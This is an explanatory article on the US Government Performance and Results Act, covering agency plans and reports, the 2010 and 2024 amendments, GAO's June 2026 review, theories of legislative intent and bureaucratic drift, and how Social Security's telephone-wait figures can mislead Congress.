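# Agency performance plans and reports under the Government Performance and Results Act

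## What the Act requires and how it is carried out today

The *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* (the Act) requires most United States federal agencies to set measurable goals, publish them every year, and report afterwards whether they met them. Congress passed it so that legislators and the public could judge agencies by their results, particularly by how far they achieve their purposes under the law. Congress amended the Act heavily in 2010 and again in 2024. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs agencies on how to follow the Act, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an audit body that works for Congress, checks whether they comply.

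### Why Congress acted

In the Act's opening findings, Congress said that federal managers had trouble improving their programs because of "insufficient articulation of program goals and inadequate information on program performance". It said legislators had similar trouble when they made policy, decided spending or oversaw programs. The Act lists six purposes, most of them about public confidence and better management. The one that bears directly on oversight is to give Congress more objective information on whether programs achieve their statutory objectives, and how well they do so for the money spent.

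The complaint arose partly from a recent scandal at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. In its report on the *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* (1993), the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs recounted testimony from Senator Bob Graham, who had led hearings into abuses at the department. Graham partly blamed Congress, which had held almost no hearings on the department in the relevant years, and those mostly in reaction to events. Richard Fogel of GAO said agencies gave legislators so little information because most did not want performance measures, since an agency without them is harder to hold to account. Comptroller General Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told the committee that his auditors wasted half their time working out what a program's goal was and where to find the data.

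The committee had also asked GAO to survey 103 agencies. About two-thirds said they had a single long-term strategic plan, and three-quarters said they collected a wide variety of performance data, but only nine reported having the staff and systems to gather results and report on them regularly. When GAO visited a sample of the agencies, it found that most used their data within individual programs and almost never to check progress toward the strategic plan.

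Earlier presidents and Congresses had tried to make that connection. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (1997) describes four government-wide attempts. Reforms after the Hoover Commission of 1949 changed the president's budget to describe activities and outputs (the amount of work done) instead of salaries and supplies. President Johnson's Planning-Programming-Budgeting System of 1965 used systems analysis to compare long-term policy options. President Nixon's Management by Objectives of 1973 held managers to agreed objectives. Under President Carter's zero-base budgeting of 1977, agencies ranked what they could achieve at several levels of funding. GAO wrote that, by general agreement, none of these attempts shifted the budget process from items of spending to results. The Johnson and Carter systems faltered largely because the executive branch designed them without Congress, so the two branches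 never agreed on what good performance would be. The 1993 Act required agencies to consult Congress on goals and tied performance plans to the activities already listed in the budget. It also emphasized outcomes (results compared with a program's purpose) over outputs. GAO still expected performance information to be only one factor in budget choices, which would remain political.

Congress phased in the new system slowly. At least ten agencies ran pilot projects in fiscal years 1994 to 1996, the first strategic plans were due in September 1997, and the first performance reports were due in March 2000. The Senate committee wanted a statute rather than a presidential directive because a new administration with other priorities could rescind or stall a directive.

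### One cycle, from plan to report

The Act's requirements apply to executive departments, government corporations and independent establishments, but not to the Central Intelligence Agency, the Postal Service, the Postal Regulatory Commission or GAO. A bureau inside a department does not count as an agency, so the department plans and reports on its behalf. In its *Overview* (2025) of the performance rules, OMB cited an executive order of that year and added that independent regulatory agencies must also follow OMB's instructions.

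The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and takes its name from the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026.

The goals in an agency's performance plan come from its strategic plan, a multi-year document that states the agency's mission and long-term goals. Each agency head must publish a strategic plan by the first Monday in February of the year after a presidential term begins. President Trump's current term began in January 2025, so the latest plans were due on February 2, 2026. OMB's *Agency Strategic Planning* (2025) required them to cover at least fiscal years 2026 through 2030. A strategic plan must also describe the resources and methods for reaching its goals, the outside factors that could prevent the agency from reaching them, and the program evaluations that informed them. While preparing the plan, the agency must consult both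 the majority and the minority on the relevant congressional committees and invite the views of people the plan could affect.

The performance plan turns those long-term goals into yearly ones. It is due by the first Monday in February each year and must cover each program activity in the agency's budget. Each plan sets goals for the current fiscal year and the next. Fiscal 2027, for example, is the next year in the plan due in February 2026 and the current year in the plan due on February 1, 2027. For every goal, the agency names a responsible official, called the goal leader, and explains how it will ensure that its data are accurate. Goals must be measurable unless OMB agrees to another form.

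OMB (2025) tells agencies to set targets they believe they can reach with the funding they are requesting, then to update the current year's goals once Congress has settled appropriations. A target for fiscal 2027 can therefore change after the year has begun. This is reasonable, since an agency that receives half the money it asked for cannot sensibly keep the same target. But anyone who compares results with goals has to know which version of the goal the agency is using.

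An agency's performance report for fiscal 2027 is due by February 27, 2028, 150 days after the fiscal year ends on September 30, 2027. The U.S. Code's section on *Agency performance reporting* requires the agency to compare its results with its goals and show results for the five preceding years. If it missed a goal, it must explain why and either give a schedule for reaching the goal or say that the goal is impractical and recommend what to do. It must also describe the sources and limits of its data, summarize any program evaluations it completed that year, and include the findings of its annual strategic review. Agencies generally release the report in February with the next performance plan and their budget requests to Congress, but a few include it in a combined financial and performance report in November.

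About two years pass between the first publication of a goal and the report on it. A legislator who read the fiscal 2027 goals in February 2026 will learn the final result in February 2028, halfway through the four years after a presidential term's first strategic plan.

Every two years, the 24 large agencies each choose a few of their performance goals, usually two to four, as agency priority goals, with ambitious targets that they can reach within about 24 months. The agency head and deputy must review progress on each goal at least once a quarter. These goals cover the leadership's most urgent concerns and, as OMB notes, do not cover an agency's whole mission. OMB also sets cross-agency priority goals for problems that no single agency can handle and for five areas of management, including information technology and federal property.

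Congress classified this planning and reporting as inherently governmental work, and only federal employees may draft the plans and reports. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs explained in 1993 that others could help, but that federal managers had to be responsible for the final product.

### Who does what

The agency head is responsible for the plans and reports. The deputy head serves as Chief Operating Officer and manages the agency's performance work, with help from a senior executive who serves as Performance Improvement Officer.

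OMB issues the detailed instructions in Part 6 of Circular A-11, its manual on the federal budget. It also decides how many priority goals each agency has, runs the public website Performance.gov, and may exempt agencies that spend $20 million a year or less. It can also withdraw its instructions, as it did in December 2020, according to HSToday's *Uncertainty in Budget Process After OMB Ends Call for Agency Performance Metrics*. This gives a White House office considerable power over plans and reports that exist partly to inform Congress. The Congressional Research Service raised this point in 2012 in *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)*, which said OMB often seeks to advance the president's policy preferences and suggested that Congress ask whether agencies and OMB were defining goals in ways that reflect the underlying statutes.

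Congressional committees receive the plans and reports, and agencies must consult the appropriate committees at least once every two years. For the cross-agency goals, OMB must consult a longer list, including the appropriations, budget and tax-writing committees of both chambers. The Congressional Research Service noted that agencies need not consult Congress specifically when they choose their own priority goals, although they are supposed to draw on their strategic plan consultations. The 2010 amendments preserved Congress's power to establish, amend, suspend or annul any agency's goals.

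GAO evaluates how agencies and OMB carry out the law and recommends changes, but it cannot order them to make those changes. Its *Government Performance Management* (September 2025) reports that 96 of the 114 recommendations GAO had made since the 2010 amendments were closed. The 18 still open were all addressed to OMB, and 11 of them concerned a complete public inventory of federal programs, which Congress had called for in 2010 and which still did not exist.

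Courts have almost no role under the Act because Congress provided in 1993 that no one outside the federal government may sue to enforce it. If an agency publishes a poor plan, or none, the remedy has to come from the president or Congress.

### What the 2010 and 2024 amendments changed

Congress rewrote most of the working provisions of the Government Performance and Results Act through the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which became law in January 2011. It made narrower changes through the Federal Agency Performance Act of 2024, which became law that December.

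| | 1993 | 2010 amendments | 2024 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | Covers at least five years; new edition at least every three | Covers at least four years; due in the February after a president's first year | No change in timing |
| Performance plan | Goals for the coming fiscal year | Goals for the current and coming years, online, with a goal leader for each | No change |
| Performance report | Due March 31, with three earlier years of results | Online, about 150 days after the fiscal year, with five earlier years | Firm 150-day deadline; must summarize the strategic review |
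| Priority goals | None | Agency goals every two years, cross-agency goals every four; quarterly reviews | Final results at the end of each goal period; two or more leaders for each cross-agency performance goal |
| Annual strategic review | None | None in statute; OMB asked for one from 2012 | A legal duty |

The 1993 committee had assumed that an agency's long-term goals would stay largely intact when the presidency changed hands, and that only priorities and methods would shift. Since 2010, however, agencies have written new strategic plans each presidential term, and each administration's own appointees oversee them. This timing gave presidents goals they could recognize as theirs, but it made comparisons across administrations harder, and the committee had considered trends over several years the most revealing information.

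One of the 2024 changes fixed a drafting mistake. The 2010 text had agencies publish their reports "no less than 150 days after" the fiscal year ended, which literally sets a minimum wait, not a deadline. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2012 that the drafters had probably meant the opposite, and Congress changed the wording to "not later than" almost thirteen years later. The same law removed a set of escalating steps that OMB and agencies had to take after missed goals.

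The main addition in 2024 was a legal requirement for annual strategic reviews, which OMB had already directed agencies to hold for a decade. At least once a year, the agency head and Chief Operating Officer must review every goal and objective in the strategic plan with the official responsible for it. They consider the past year's progress and the likelihood of success, using program evaluations and statistics as well as performance figures, and decide whether they need better evidence. They then assess whether the agency's programs, regulations and policies are contributing to the goal as planned, identify risks, and work out remedies for the goals at greatest risk of not being met. The review requires leaders to check for progress toward long-term goals, because an agency can meet a yearly target for calls answered or grants awarded without making any.

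### GAO's review of June 2026

Congress gave GAO 18 months to examine how the 2024 law was working, and GAO delivered *Government Performance Management* (2026) on the deadline, June 23, 2026. GAO divided the strategic review provisions into 15 requirements and compared them with OMB's guidance and with the internal procedures of the Departments of Homeland Security, State and the Treasury and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. It rated each requirement as addressed, partially addressed or not addressed. GAO chose these four agencies from 13 it had studied before, so the findings do not necessarily apply to the whole government. It examined only procedures and whether reviews took place, and did not test whether any agency's performance figures were right.

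OMB's guidance of August 2025 fully addressed 10 of the 15 requirements. Four of the five shortfalls concern who takes part in the review. OMB told agencies that the head and the Chief Operating Officer should lead it with the Performance Improvement Officer's support, as Congress prescribed. But the guidance left out a role for goal leaders and for the senior officials in charge of data, evaluation and statistics, and it did not tell agencies to involve outsiders who contribute to a goal. These omissions matter because an evaluation officer or a state government that delivers the program is well placed to point out when a favorable number is misleading.

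The fifth shortfall concerns publication. In *Data-Driven Performance and Strategic Reviews* (2025), OMB told agencies that in a presidential transition year they need not report on goals from the previous administration's strategic plan that they judge to be out of line with current policy. GAO called this incorrect because Congress made no such exception. OMB had included similar wording in its guidance since 2017, when the reviews rested on OMB's own authority and it was free to make exceptions. The exception deprives Congress of a good deal of information, although new leaders have little use for progress reports on goals they have dropped. Agencies decide which goals to leave out, and they are most likely to omit those the new administration likes least, even if the statutes behind them have not changed.

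Three of the four agencies held no strategic review in 2025. Their reasons differed:

- State officials said that the department was busy with restructuring, and that its reviews of contracts and foreign assistance had served a similar purpose.
- Treasury officials put their effort into the next strategic plan, for which they gathered the views of about 80 of the department's leaders.
- GSA officials said that OMB had instructed them in July 2025 not to hold one. They gave GAO no document to support this, GAO could not confirm it with OMB, and the other three agencies reported no such instruction. If the account is accurate, the instruction came a month before OMB published guidance telling every agency to hold a review each year.

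Some allowance should be made because the law was new and OMB took eight months to issue guidance on it. But the lack of new guidance did not make a review impossible. Homeland Security began one in the autumn of 2024 under the older practice and completed it in the spring of 2025, and its officials told GAO that the review had informed decisions about resources.

Treasury and Homeland Security, which have long experience with such reviews, had written procedures that addressed 13 and 12 of the 15 requirements, respectively. Both fell short on involving outsiders. GSA could provide only a six-page general policy from 2023, which mentions strategic reviews once, as one of the Performance Improvement Officer's responsibilities. State officials said they wrote new procedures each year and had none that reflected the 2024 law.

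The government-wide part of the system was in a worse state. In December 2025 the White House released its *President's Management Agenda* (2025), with eight goals and 30 objectives, and presented it as meeting the statutory duty to set priority goals. GAO accepted that the goals came out within the president's first year, as Congress required. But when the president's budget came out on April 3, 2026, two months late, OMB did not identify which items were the official cross-agency goals or publish the plans for achieving them, which were due at the same time. GAO questioned OMB in December 2025 and again in March 2026 but had received no answers by June.

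OMB had archived the previous administration's material on Performance.gov and posted the new management agenda, but by June 2026 GAO found no other updates. The law also requires the site to carry every agency's plans and reports, along with quarterly results for the agency priority goals. Agencies must still post their plans and reports on their own websites, so the gap on Performance.gov does not mean the documents are missing. But a citizen or committee aide has to look for them agency by agency, which Congress meant to prevent when it ordered a single site in 2010.

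GAO made seven recommendations: two to OMB on its guidance, two to State, and one to each of the other three agencies. State and the other three agencies agreed with theirs, and OMB did not comment. OMB revises Circular A-11 every year, so it could correct the faults in the August 2025 edition in the next one.

Agencies produced some of the documents due in 2026. State published its strategic plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2030 in January, ahead of the deadline, and Treasury published its own in April, the same month as the late budget. Treasury scheduled a strategic review for May 2026 and GSA planned one for the spring, while State told GAO in June that it had not set a date. The next performance reports, on fiscal 2026, are due by February 27, 2027. They will be the first since the change of administration to cover a year outside the presidential transition, so agencies should have no grounds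 to invoke OMB's exception.

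## How a legislative purpose becomes a measurable goal

A statute that creates a federal program usually states the program's purpose without setting a numerical target for each year. Officials turn the purpose into a target in several steps, and at each step they decide which part of the purpose to keep. The performance report only compares results with targets, so its value to Congress depends on those earlier decisions.

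### From statute to target

An invented job-training program shows the whole chain.

| Link | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The purpose Congress enacted | Help unemployed adults find and keep work |
| Mission statement | The agency's major functions, in a few sentences | Give every worker the chance of a good job |
| Strategic goal | A long-term result | More trainees in lasting employment by 2030 |
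| Performance goal | A level of performance for one fiscal year | In fiscal 2027, 70 percent of former trainees have a job six months after finishing |
| Indicator | The value the agency measures | Share of former trainees with a job after six months |
| Target | The level that value should reach | 70 percent |

OMB recommends a mission statement of one to three sentences, two to five strategic goals, and two to five objectives under each goal. A department that follows this advice has at most 25 objectives to cover all its work. Each performance goal must serve the strategic plan, and the agency must explain how it does. Congress also barred agencies from submitting a performance plan for any year that their current strategic plan does not cover.

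The rules for connecting strategic goals to statutes are much looser. Congress did not require agencies to cite the statutes behind their missions, or to show that their strategic goals cover everything those statutes require of them. OMB's *Agency Performance Planning and Reporting* (2025) suggests that the yearly plan include a short overview, which may mention "key legislative authorities". A reader can therefore trace a target to a strategic goal within the agency's own documents, but has to read the statute to judge whether that goal fits it.

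In the example, the agency has turned "keep work" into "have a job after six months". The goal leaves out pay, hours, and whether trainees would have found jobs anyway. The agency's choice of six months is defensible, since waiting five years to measure lasting employment would leave it with nothing to report in the meantime. Congress sometimes makes such choices itself, as in the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, which measures job-training programs partly by participants' employment in the second and fourth quarters after they leave.

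### What counts as an outcome

Congress defined the main terms in section 1115(h) of the U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* title:

- A **performance goal** is a target level of performance, expressed as a tangible, measurable objective, against which people can compare actual achievement.
- A **performance indicator** is a particular value or characteristic used to measure output or outcome.
- An **output measure** is a tabulation, calculation or recording of activity or effort, in numbers or in words.
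- An **outcome measure** is an assessment of a program activity's results "compared to its intended purpose".
- An **efficiency measure** is a ratio of inputs, such as costs or hours worked, to outputs or outcomes.
- A **customer service measure** is an assessment of service delivery, which can cover quality, timeliness and satisfaction.

Only the definition of an outcome measure mentions purpose. A clerk can count the people who complete a training course without knowing its purpose, but someone has to decide what that purpose is before the outcome can be measured. The definition leaves open whether the intention that counts is that of the Congress that passed the law, the present Congress, the president or the agency. Because the agency writes the plan, its interpretation prevails unless OMB or Congress objects.

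An indicator may measure either an output or an outcome, so a performance goal made entirely of outputs still fits the definitions. The Senate committee that wrote the 1993 law warned that performance plans commonly rely too much on outputs, according to GAO's *Agency Performance Plan* (2020), a guide to the requirements and their legislative history. For job training, the committee considered the number of clients who complete a program an output and a rise in their rate of long-term employment an outcome. It thought outputs were useful to managers, especially alongside unit costs, but wanted the figures reported to OMB and Congress to be mainly outcomes.

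The law requires a "balanced set" of indicators for each performance goal, including customer service, efficiency, output and outcome indicators "as appropriate". The 1993 committee explained that most managers have to balance several subgoals, and that a single measure could reward them for achieving one at the expense of the others. If cost per trainee were the only indicator, a manager could improve it by shortening the course. A second indicator, on employment, would make that harder to do unnoticed. The words "as appropriate" weaken this protection considerably, because they let an agency decide that an outcome indicator does not suit a particular goal. Congress also did not weight the indicators, so a plan can contain all four kinds and still lead managers to focus mostly on the one that is easiest to improve.

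### Work that resists numbers

When an agency and OMB agree that they cannot express a program activity's goals in an objective, quantifiable and measurable form, OMB may authorize a description instead. The description usually consists of two statements, one of a minimally effective program and one of a successful program. These must be precise enough for an independent person to determine accurately whether the program meets them. OMB may also approve a different description that meets the same standard, or the agency may explain why no form of goal is practical.

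The agency's report must then compare its results with the descriptions and disclose whether the program fell short of either one. "Strengthen relations with allies" would not meet this requirement, because nobody could use it to tell a successful program from a minimally effective one. The 1993 committee urged managers not to give up on measurable goals too quickly, asking how anyone could detect waste or ineffectiveness in a program whose managers could not define the difference between success and failure.

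An agency could also avoid an awkward goal by merging the activity into a larger one. The performance plan must cover every program activity in the budget, but agencies may merge or split activities. The 1993 committee allowed this because budget accounts vary so much that one may list ten or more activities while another lumps very different work together, and because it wanted plans to inform readers without overwhelming them. But Congress barred mergers that "omit or minimize the significance of" any activity that is a major function or operation of the agency. If paying benefits and investigating fraud are both major functions of an agency, for example, it cannot cover both with a goal that addresses only one. The agency makes the first judgment about which activities are major.

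Congress also requires agencies to identify low-priority program activities, based on how much each contributes to the mission, and to justify their choices with evidence. Legislators could learn from that analysis which parts of a statute an agency takes least seriously. But OMB instructs agencies to insert a standard sentence referring readers to the president's budget for the list, which moves the explanation of priorities from the agency's own plan to a White House document.

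### Who chooses the numbers

Agencies draft their goals, and OMB reviews and clears them. For the strategic plans due in February 2026, OMB told agencies to submit draft missions and strategic goals by May 30, 2025, full drafts in September, and final drafts on December 3. The yearly performance plans were due for clearance in January, three weeks before the budget's planned release.

Agency priority goals followed much the same timetable. OMB's *Agency Priority Goals* (2025) set a two-year period starting on October 1, 2025, two months before agencies had to submit the final wording and four months before planned publication. About a sixth of the period would pass before the public could see the goals.

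OMB wants targets to fit the administration's priorities and the requested funding, and to follow any directives in the "passback", its reply to an agency's budget request. Congress has less formal power over targets. Agencies must consult its committees on strategic plans but do not need their approval, and for the yearly performance plan they only have to notify Congress that it is available.

Agencies can also change the numbers easily. OMB describes the yearly cycle as an opportunity to revise, drop or add goals and indicators when performance reviews support a change or policy priorities have evolved. An agency does not have to report results for a goal it drops. Fiscal 2025, for example, began under one president and ended under another. During 2025, agencies published revised goals for that fiscal year, and OMB told them to report against the revised goals only.

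A change in policy is a much broader reason for revising a goal than a change in funding, and an agency can cite it even when its funding and statute have not changed. The requirement to report results for five earlier years helps only as long as the agency keeps using the same indicator.

An agency may change its strategic plan before the next one is due, but it must notify and consult Congress, and OMB expects to review significant changes. The yearly goal is therefore the easiest part of the chain to change, and it is also the part the agency measures its results against in the performance report.

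### Whose purpose counts

To judge whether a goal still serves a statute, a reader needs some idea of the statute's purpose. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that legislative intent is a contradiction in terms, because each of the 535 members of Congress may have an intention but Congress as a whole has no single one.

Part of the argument rests on a mathematical problem with majority voting. Suppose three legislators are writing the job-training law and could choose as its main purpose lasting employment, quick placement, or help for the people hardest to employ. Their rankings are as follows:

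- Legislator A prefers lasting employment, then quick placement, then the hardest to employ.
- Legislator B prefers quick placement, then the hardest to employ, then lasting employment.
- Legislator C prefers the hardest to employ, then lasting employment, then quick placement.

A and C prefer lasting employment to quick placement. A and B prefer quick placement to helping the hardest to employ. But B and C prefer helping the hardest to employ to lasting employment, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whatever purpose ends up in the law, a majority would have preferred another, and the order of the votes may decide the winner. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows more generally that when at least two people choose among at least three options, no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of preferences.

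Lupia and McCubbins, in *Lost in Translation* (2005), replied that Shepsle and others had concluded too much from the theorem. Arrow proved that each rule fails for at least one set of preferences, but not how often such sets occur. If legislator C in the example merely swaps the first two choices, lasting employment beats both alternatives and the circle disappears. Related results on the instability of majority voting assume that legislators are certain about consequences and have unlimited resources for changing the law. Lupia and McCubbins accepted that the theory can make a collective intention hard to identify, but denied that it makes the idea meaningless. The mathematical part of their reply seems right.

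Shepsle had another argument that does not depend on voting cycles. In *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994) imagined two factions that need each other's votes for an air-pollution law. One wants unqualified protection of air quality, while the other would allow some deterioration where the air is very clean. If neither can accept the other's approach alone, they can compromise, say nothing, or write both approaches into the law and let courts and officials resolve the conflict. Jorgensen and Shepsle compared that last choice to taking a 50-50 chance of $100 over a certain $50. A contradiction or a gap in the statute may therefore be deliberate. Members also vote on large bills as a whole and seldom on each part, so a majority for a bill may not have wanted every purpose in it.

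An agency has to publish a performance goal every February, whereas a court can wait until someone brings a dispute. If the agency chooses an indicator for air quality in the cleanest areas, it takes a position on the question that the two factions left open. Critics might say that the agency had departed from the law's purpose, but its officials could reply, with some justification, that the law had two purposes.

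In *Legislative Intent* (1994), McNollgast, the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, took a more hopeful view. They treat a law as a bargain among the members who passed it. To find its terms, they would look first at pivotal people, such as committee chairs who could have stopped the bill, and give most weight to actions that required some sacrifice or statements that could bring a penalty if false. They would discount "cheap talk", such as speeches with no consequences. They tested this approach on two rulings that environmentalists welcomed. In their reading, a 1971 decision applying the National Environmental Policy Act to the Atomic Energy Commission rested on trustworthy evidence of the bargain, but a 1972 decision that the Clean Air Act required the government to protect areas with very clean air relied mainly on statements of the kind they would discount.

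Jorgensen and Shepsle doubted that judges could apply the method reliably. For example, a legislator may vote for an amendment hoping to kill a bill, and so appear to support a law that he or she opposed.

Other scholars have tried to interpret statutes without assuming that Congress has a collective mind. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, observed that otherwise opposed schools of legal thought agree that Congress has no subjective intention on the difficult questions that usually reach court. Victoria Nourse, in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, countered that groups do make decisions, and that "intent" is the meaning of those decisions in their legislative context. The law professor Bernard Bell argued that legislators' public explanations of a law deserve weight because they are public, whether or not they reveal what members privately wanted. *Legislation, Planning and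 Deliberation* describes a similar option, which treats legislative intent as a rationale that readers supply to make sense of a statute rather than a cause of its enactment.

To judge performance goals, it is enough to define legislative purpose publicly, as what a statute sets an agency up to achieve, as far as its text and history show. This definition will not settle every dispute, but it often rules out some answers. McNollgast's *The Political Economy of Law* makes a related point about Arrow's theorem, under which people can sometimes judge one outcome worse than another, even though they cannot always do so. All three legislators in the example could agree that a job-training program had failed if it enrolled thousands of people who already had secure jobs.

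### How an agency drifts

Political scientists use "bureaucratic drift" for the gap between the policy a winning coalition agreed on and the one an agency carries out. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989), which did much to shape the idea, argues that drift can last even when most of the people who passed the law object to it.

Suppose a policy can lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 10. The House would most like 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and they settle on 5. The agency's leaders prefer 7 and carry out the law at 7. The House and Senate would both like to return to 5, but the president prefers 7 to 5 and can veto their bill. Unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override, the agency's policy stands. If the agency moved to 10, all three could agree to bring it back to 8. An agency is therefore fairly safe as long as its policy stays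 between the positions its overseers prefer.

McCubbins and colleagues emphasized procedures that legislators impose in advance, because correcting an agency after it has acted is so difficult. The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments had let the new Environmental Protection Agency make rules informally, with few procedural requirements. In 1977 Congress required the agency to keep a fuller written record and to state its intentions and reasons more clearly. Publishing performance goals can serve a similar function, since an agency must then disclose its aims before it acts.

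They work less well if the goals change as the agency's policy changes. In the example, the president's budget office clears the goals, so the agency could adopt a target that fits policy 7, reach it and report success. *Political Control, Bureaucratic Responsiveness, and Agency Structure*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, examined federal executives' perceptions and found that agencies with several missions put the president's policy demands ahead of those of Congress. Most large departments have several missions, so the finding may apply to them, though perceptions are not a direct measure of behavior.

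An agency's results can change for reasons other than its own actions. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use "policy drift" for a different problem, in which the rules stay the same while circumstances change. A training program for a shrinking trade could follow its original rules and place fewer people in work each year. Callander and Krehbiel also study drift caused by changing circumstances, which an agency with enough discretion may be able to correct. A new performance goal may therefore be a sign of drift or a correction for it. To tell which, a reader has to compare the goal with the statute as well as with last year's plan.

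### Where measurable goals fit

How well a number can represent a purpose depends largely on the kind of work an agency does. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do (outputs) and what difference that work makes (outcomes).

| Wilson's type | Outputs observable? | Outcomes observable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
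| Production | Yes | Yes | Social Security Administration, when it pays retirement benefits |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| Craft | No | Yes | Wage and Hour Division |
| Coping | No | No | State Department, when it conducts diplomacy |

Measurable goals suit the Social Security Administration's retirement payments best. Managers can count claims and check whether each person received the right amount on time, which is close to the program's purpose. Even here, an indicator such as average telephone waiting time must be used with care. The agency's disability program is harder to measure because staff must judge whether an applicant can work.

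Managers at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can count workplace inspections and citations, but they cannot easily tell whether a particular visit prevented an injury, and an illness from a chemical may take decades to appear. National injury rates are closer to the agency's purpose, although they also change when employment shifts from construction sites to offices. A plan for such an agency will tend to rely mostly on outputs, such as the number of inspections, because its managers can defend those numbers.

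Managers at the Wage and Hour Division, which enforces minimum-wage and overtime law, cannot observe most of their investigators' work. But the division can check whether employers pay the wages they owe and obey the law afterwards. An outcome goal therefore makes more sense than a quota of cases, which might lead investigators to choose the easiest ones.

Diplomatic work is even harder to measure. Much of it takes place in private conversations, and a foreign government may sign or reject an agreement for reasons unrelated to the diplomats' efforts. Descriptions of successful and minimally effective work may fit better than a number, though an independent person would still struggle to judge which description the work met. Some goals would also reveal a negotiating position. Congress anticipated this and allowed agencies to put properly classified parts of their plans in a secret appendix.

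These types describe kinds of work more than whole agencies. The safety inspectors and the wage investigators both work for the Department of Labor, which plans and reports for the two bureaus together. One percentage in the department's plan may therefore show that workers received their wages, while another may show only that inspectors made their visits.

Wilson warned that work with measurable results tends to drive out work without them. The Act adds to that pressure by requiring numerical goals for every kind of work unless OMB permits another form. The risk is probably greatest in procedural agencies. They can accurately count much of what they do, so they have little reason to ask for a descriptive goal, and Congress may see every target met without learning whether the work did any good.

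## What an accurate performance figure can leave out

A correct count can still mislead Congress, even for government work that is relatively easy to count, such as answering the telephone. The Social Security Administration (SSA) reported an average speed of answer of 15 minutes on its national line in fiscal 2025, against a target of 18, and its inspector general, an independent auditor inside the agency, confirmed the figures. But most of the people who reached an employee had accepted a callback, and SSA counted their waits as zero in that average.

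### Three tests of a reported result

Suppose a hospital reports that its emergency patients waited an average of 20 minutes. Verification checks whether staff recorded the times properly and calculated the average correctly. Validation checks whether the figure measures what the hospital says it measures. If the recorded wait starts when a nurse opens the patient's file, but patients stand in line for half an hour before that, the figure passes verification but fails validation. Completeness is whether the data cover all the patients they should. Patients who gave up and went home have no recorded wait, so the average omits them even if every recorded time is accurate.

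Officials often use "completeness" more narrowly. *Performance Plans*, a 1999 GAO report on how agencies can check their data, treats completeness as part of verification, along with accuracy and consistency. SSA defines it as a check for missing entries. By that standard the hospital's data are complete, since every patient who saw a doctor has a record. Congress needs data that are complete in the broader sense, because it wants to know about everyone a program is meant to serve.

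An agency can verify a figure by rerunning the calculation on its raw data. The other two tests take more judgment, because someone has to reread the goal and work out whose experience it concerns.

### What agencies must disclose about their data

The U.S. Code requires each performance report to describe how the agency ensures that its data are accurate and reliable. The description must identify:

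- how the agency verified and validated the values it measured;
- where the data came from;
- how accurate they need to be for their intended use;
- any limitations at that level of accuracy;
- how the agency compensated for those limitations, if it had to.

Agencies have a similar duty in their performance plans. OMB defines "intended use" as the specific purpose the information will serve, and says that high-stakes decisions should rest on several kinds of sound evidence where possible. It lists incomplete data among the limitations that can lead to a wrong assessment. A rule that counts some callers' waits as zero would produce data with this limitation.

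The U.S. Code's *Program performance reports*, a section that Congress replaced in the 2010 amendments, required the agency head to assess the "completeness and reliability" of the data and describe any material inadequacies. The current section covers accuracy and reliability but does not mention completeness.

Agencies were not very candid under the older requirement to assess the completeness and reliability of their performance data. GAO's *Performance Reporting* (2002) examined the fiscal 2000 reports of 24 large agencies and found that only five had included such an assessment in the letters accompanying their reports. None of the 24 named a material inadequacy, although the inspectors general at 11 of them had raised concerns about data quality when discussing their agency's main management challenges.

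GAO's *Managing for Results* (2015) examined how six agencies (Agriculture, Defense, Homeland Security, Interior, Labor and NASA) explained the data behind their priority goals. All six described their data checks in general terms, but their plans and reports addressed all five items for only three of 23 goals, all at Homeland Security. A general description of a department's data checks does not help a reader decide whether to trust a particular number.

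GAO closed all its recommendations from that review as implemented, though Interior did not finish until May 2023. Several of the agencies complied by sending readers of their reports to Performance.gov for the details. This works only if OMB keeps the site current, and as of June 2026 OMB had not answered GAO's questions about its plans to do so.

OMB's instructions also make it easy to write general statements, because an agency may use a single appendix on verification and validation for both its plan and its report. In the appendix to its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027*, SSA lists audit trails, restricted access, separation of duties and management reviews, and says it assesses data for accuracy, consistency, completeness and timeliness. It defines accuracy as how well the data follow its own definitions and rules, so a figure can be fully accurate in this sense even when the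 definition is flawed. SSA doesn't explain how it treats callbacks, either in the appendix or beside the telephone result.

### Social Security's telephone target

SSA made shorter telephone waits one of its priority goals for fiscal 2024 and 2025. The goal's original page on Performance.gov, *Improve the National 800 Number Service*, set a target of a 12-minute average speed of answer by September 30, 2025. It called the target "aspirational" because SSA was adopting a new telephone system during a hiring freeze. SSA's *Annual Performance Report FY 2024*, which the acting commissioner signed in January 2025, still listed the 12-minute target.

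SSA later relaxed the target from 12 minutes to 18. Its report for fiscal 2025 gives the 18-minute target, the 15-minute result and the words "Target Met", but doesn't mention the original target. OMB's instructions for that year allowed this. The full-year result would have missed the original target by three minutes, while September's average of 7 minutes would have met it. The phrase "by September 30" could perhaps refer to either figure.

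The revised goal on SSA's *Social Security performance* page was an average wait of 18 minutes "while increasing the percentage of calls answered". The second part was a sensible safeguard, because an agency can shorten the average wait by letting fewer callers into the queue. The fiscal 2025 performance report leaves that part out and gives no result for it. According to figures SSA published later, the answer rate was 48.4 percent in the first seven months of fiscal 2025, down from 54.7 percent in the same months a year earlier. It had risen to 75 percent by the same point in fiscal 2026.

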